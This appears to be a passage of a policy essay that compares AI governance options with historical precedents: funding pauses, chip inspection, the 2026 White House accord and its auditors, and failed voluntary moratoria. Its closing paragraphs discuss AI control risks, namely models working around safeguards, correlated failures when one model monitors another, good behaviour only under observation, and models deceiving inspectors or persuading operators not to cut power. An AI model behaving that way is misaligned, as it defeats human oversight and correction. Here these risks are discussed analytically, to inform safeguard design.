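| The funder sees projects before they start | Partly, because developers plan a run's size but can't be sure what the model will be able to do | Compulsory notice of large runs |
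| Waiting costs researchers little | No, rivals may take their customers | All developers stop together, with antitrust permission |
| People know what would end the pause | Not yet | Safety tests that developers and regulators agree on beforehand |

If Washington withdrew every public grant for AI research, the leading developers would carry on, because they rely on private money. The National Science Foundation had about $9 billion in 2024 for all the fields it supports, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested more than $300 billion in capital projects in 2025, much of it in data centres. The cuts would mostly stop university researchers, including some who independently test the companies' models.

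A government could instead attach safety conditions to its contracts, much as the July 2026 pathogen policy attaches them to grants. These would influence a company only to the extent that it wanted government business. Suppliers have more leverage. Boyer and Cohen, who were among the scientists who asked for a pause in 1974, controlled the enzyme and the plasmid that others needed, and the chip designer Nvidia now has a similar position in AI. But Nvidia would lose revenue by withholding chips, whereas Boyer and Cohen lost little by withholding their materials.

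That leaves a law requiring a licence for training runs. Because this would not be a funding pause, its supporters could not cite the 2014 pause as evidence that it would work and would need a different precedent, such as the licensing of nuclear reactors. Regulators would also need a way to find unlicensed training runs.

### Testing inspection of scarce materials

Nuclear inspection works because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, and because diverting either leaves a shortage that inspectors can measure.

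| What inspection needs | Does AI have it? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A material that the dangerous work can't do without | Yes, for the largest training runs | None needed for now |
| A physical minimum for the amount required | No known minimum | Lower legal thresholds as algorithms improve |
| Few producers | Yes, for advanced chips | None needed |
| A material that nobody can copy | True of chips but not of weights | Strong security before release, nothing afterwards |
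| Owners who admit inspectors | Untested | Monitoring devices that reveal only agreed facts |
| A benefit for joining | Nobody has offered one | Guaranteed supplies of chips |

Inspection could work only for a limited time because there is no fixed minimum number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed every eight months, the rate Epoch AI estimated, a training run that takes 29,000 chips today would take only 100 after 8.2 halvings, or about five and a half years. Searching for 100 chips would be more like finding a hidden vial of microbes than auditing a plutonium plant. Better chips would shorten the five and a half years, and slower progress in algorithms would lengthen it.

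Inspection therefore transfers to the training of new frontier models, though only for some years at any given level of ability. It does not transfer to models whose weights are already public. It still transfers better than the funding pause, because governments could negotiate the most important conditions it lacks, which are access for inspectors and a reason to join. The funding pause would require public grants to be the main source of money for AI, and negotiation could not bring that about.

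### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is two pages long. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems;
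- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. According to the White House's account, which Reuters reported in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still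 voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The four layers resemble the way public companies check their accounts more than anything in biology or arms control. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, a 2002 US law required executives to vouch for their financial controls and outside auditors to test them, and set up a board to inspect the auditors. Those checks depend on common accounting standards and legal penalties. The AI companies have neither; each will set its own minimum standards in January. An accountant can also compare the books with the bank's records, while an alignment auditor has to interpret tests that the model may recognise as tests.

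Among the scientific precedents, the accord is closest to the Asilomar rules and COSPAR's planetary protection policy, because in each case practitioners agreed to restrain themselves. But the accord names kinds of risk without setting a level at which a company must stop, whereas Asilomar assigned particular precautions to particular experiments and COSPAR sets a numerical limit on spores that engineers can check.

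The accord also repeats a promise of outside security testing before release that companies had already made in voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Fifteen companies made those commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them later, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Five of the accord's six companies, all except Musk's, had signed them.

The accord's biggest gap is enforcement. Under the pathogen policy that the same administration issued two months earlier, scientists who break the rules can lose their federal funding, whereas a company that ignores the accord only breaks a promise that Trump called morally binding. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has since told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

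Most outside analysts thought the pact did not go far enough. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that such a pledge won't slow anyone down as long as racing ahead brings greater rewards than avoiding safety failures. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) calls for backing the pledge with binding enforcement or federal oversight. By contrast, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

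Voluntary rules can be a useful start. The NIH turned the Asilomar scheme into conditions for its grants within about 16 months, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to put its measures into law. But the NIH already had grants to attach conditions to in 1976, whereas Congress would have to create the equivalent power for AI. A law could also cover developers that did not sign the accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon, though Moonshot and other Chinese developers would still be largely out of its reach.

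### Objections to reasoning from precedent

People can usually find a precedent for the policy they already want, such as nuclear treaties for inspection or the internet for openness. Vermeer chose the four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, so the study has some of this bias, though Vermeer also looked for cases that differed from one another. Bartha's conditions help because they require advocates to explain why a measure worked. Someone who attributes the nuclear treaty's success to fear of catastrophe has to explain why the biological treaty has no inspectors, and someone who attributes the internet's success to openness has to say what would happen if the technology were dangerous.

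This doesn't remove the bias, because an advocate can also choose a convenient explanation. With so few cases, several explanations usually fit. The success of the 1974 pause, for example, has more than one plausible cause, and a single case isn't enough to tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy can also become entrenched when it leads people to construct data that conform to it.

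People may also remember successes better than failures. Asilomar is famous, but a later attempt at restraint in genetics went much worse. In 2015 scientists called for a moratorium on altering human embryos in ways that children would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. When scientists proposed a global moratorium in 2019, leading colleagues opposed it.

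Vermeer attributes the difference partly to larger commercial interests, more people with a stake in the outcome, and ethical questions that were harder to settle than laboratory safety. All three apply to AI, so the failure is probably a better guide than Asilomar to how a voluntary pause would go. Looking for failures only partly corrects the bias, because some successes also go unrecorded, such as when a scientist quietly decides against a dangerous experiment.

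The hardest objection to answer is that an AI system might deliberately work around its safeguards, which plutonium and microbes cannot do. The nearest precedents involve people. Iraq hid a weapons programme from nuclear inspectors, and armies have to guard nuclear weapons against their own staff.

The United States requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon. The rule works because two people are unlikely to betray their duty at the same time. AI companies could likewise have one model check another, but two copies of the same model may share a fault, and even different models may have learned the same fault from similar training data. The checks would need monitors that fail independently, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that.

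A model may behave well in tests only because it is being observed. This matters less for safeguards that don't rely on test behaviour. An inspector can still count chips, and an operator can still cut the power to a data centre. Both safeguards would become less reliable if a model could deceive the inspector or persuade the operator to leave the power on.
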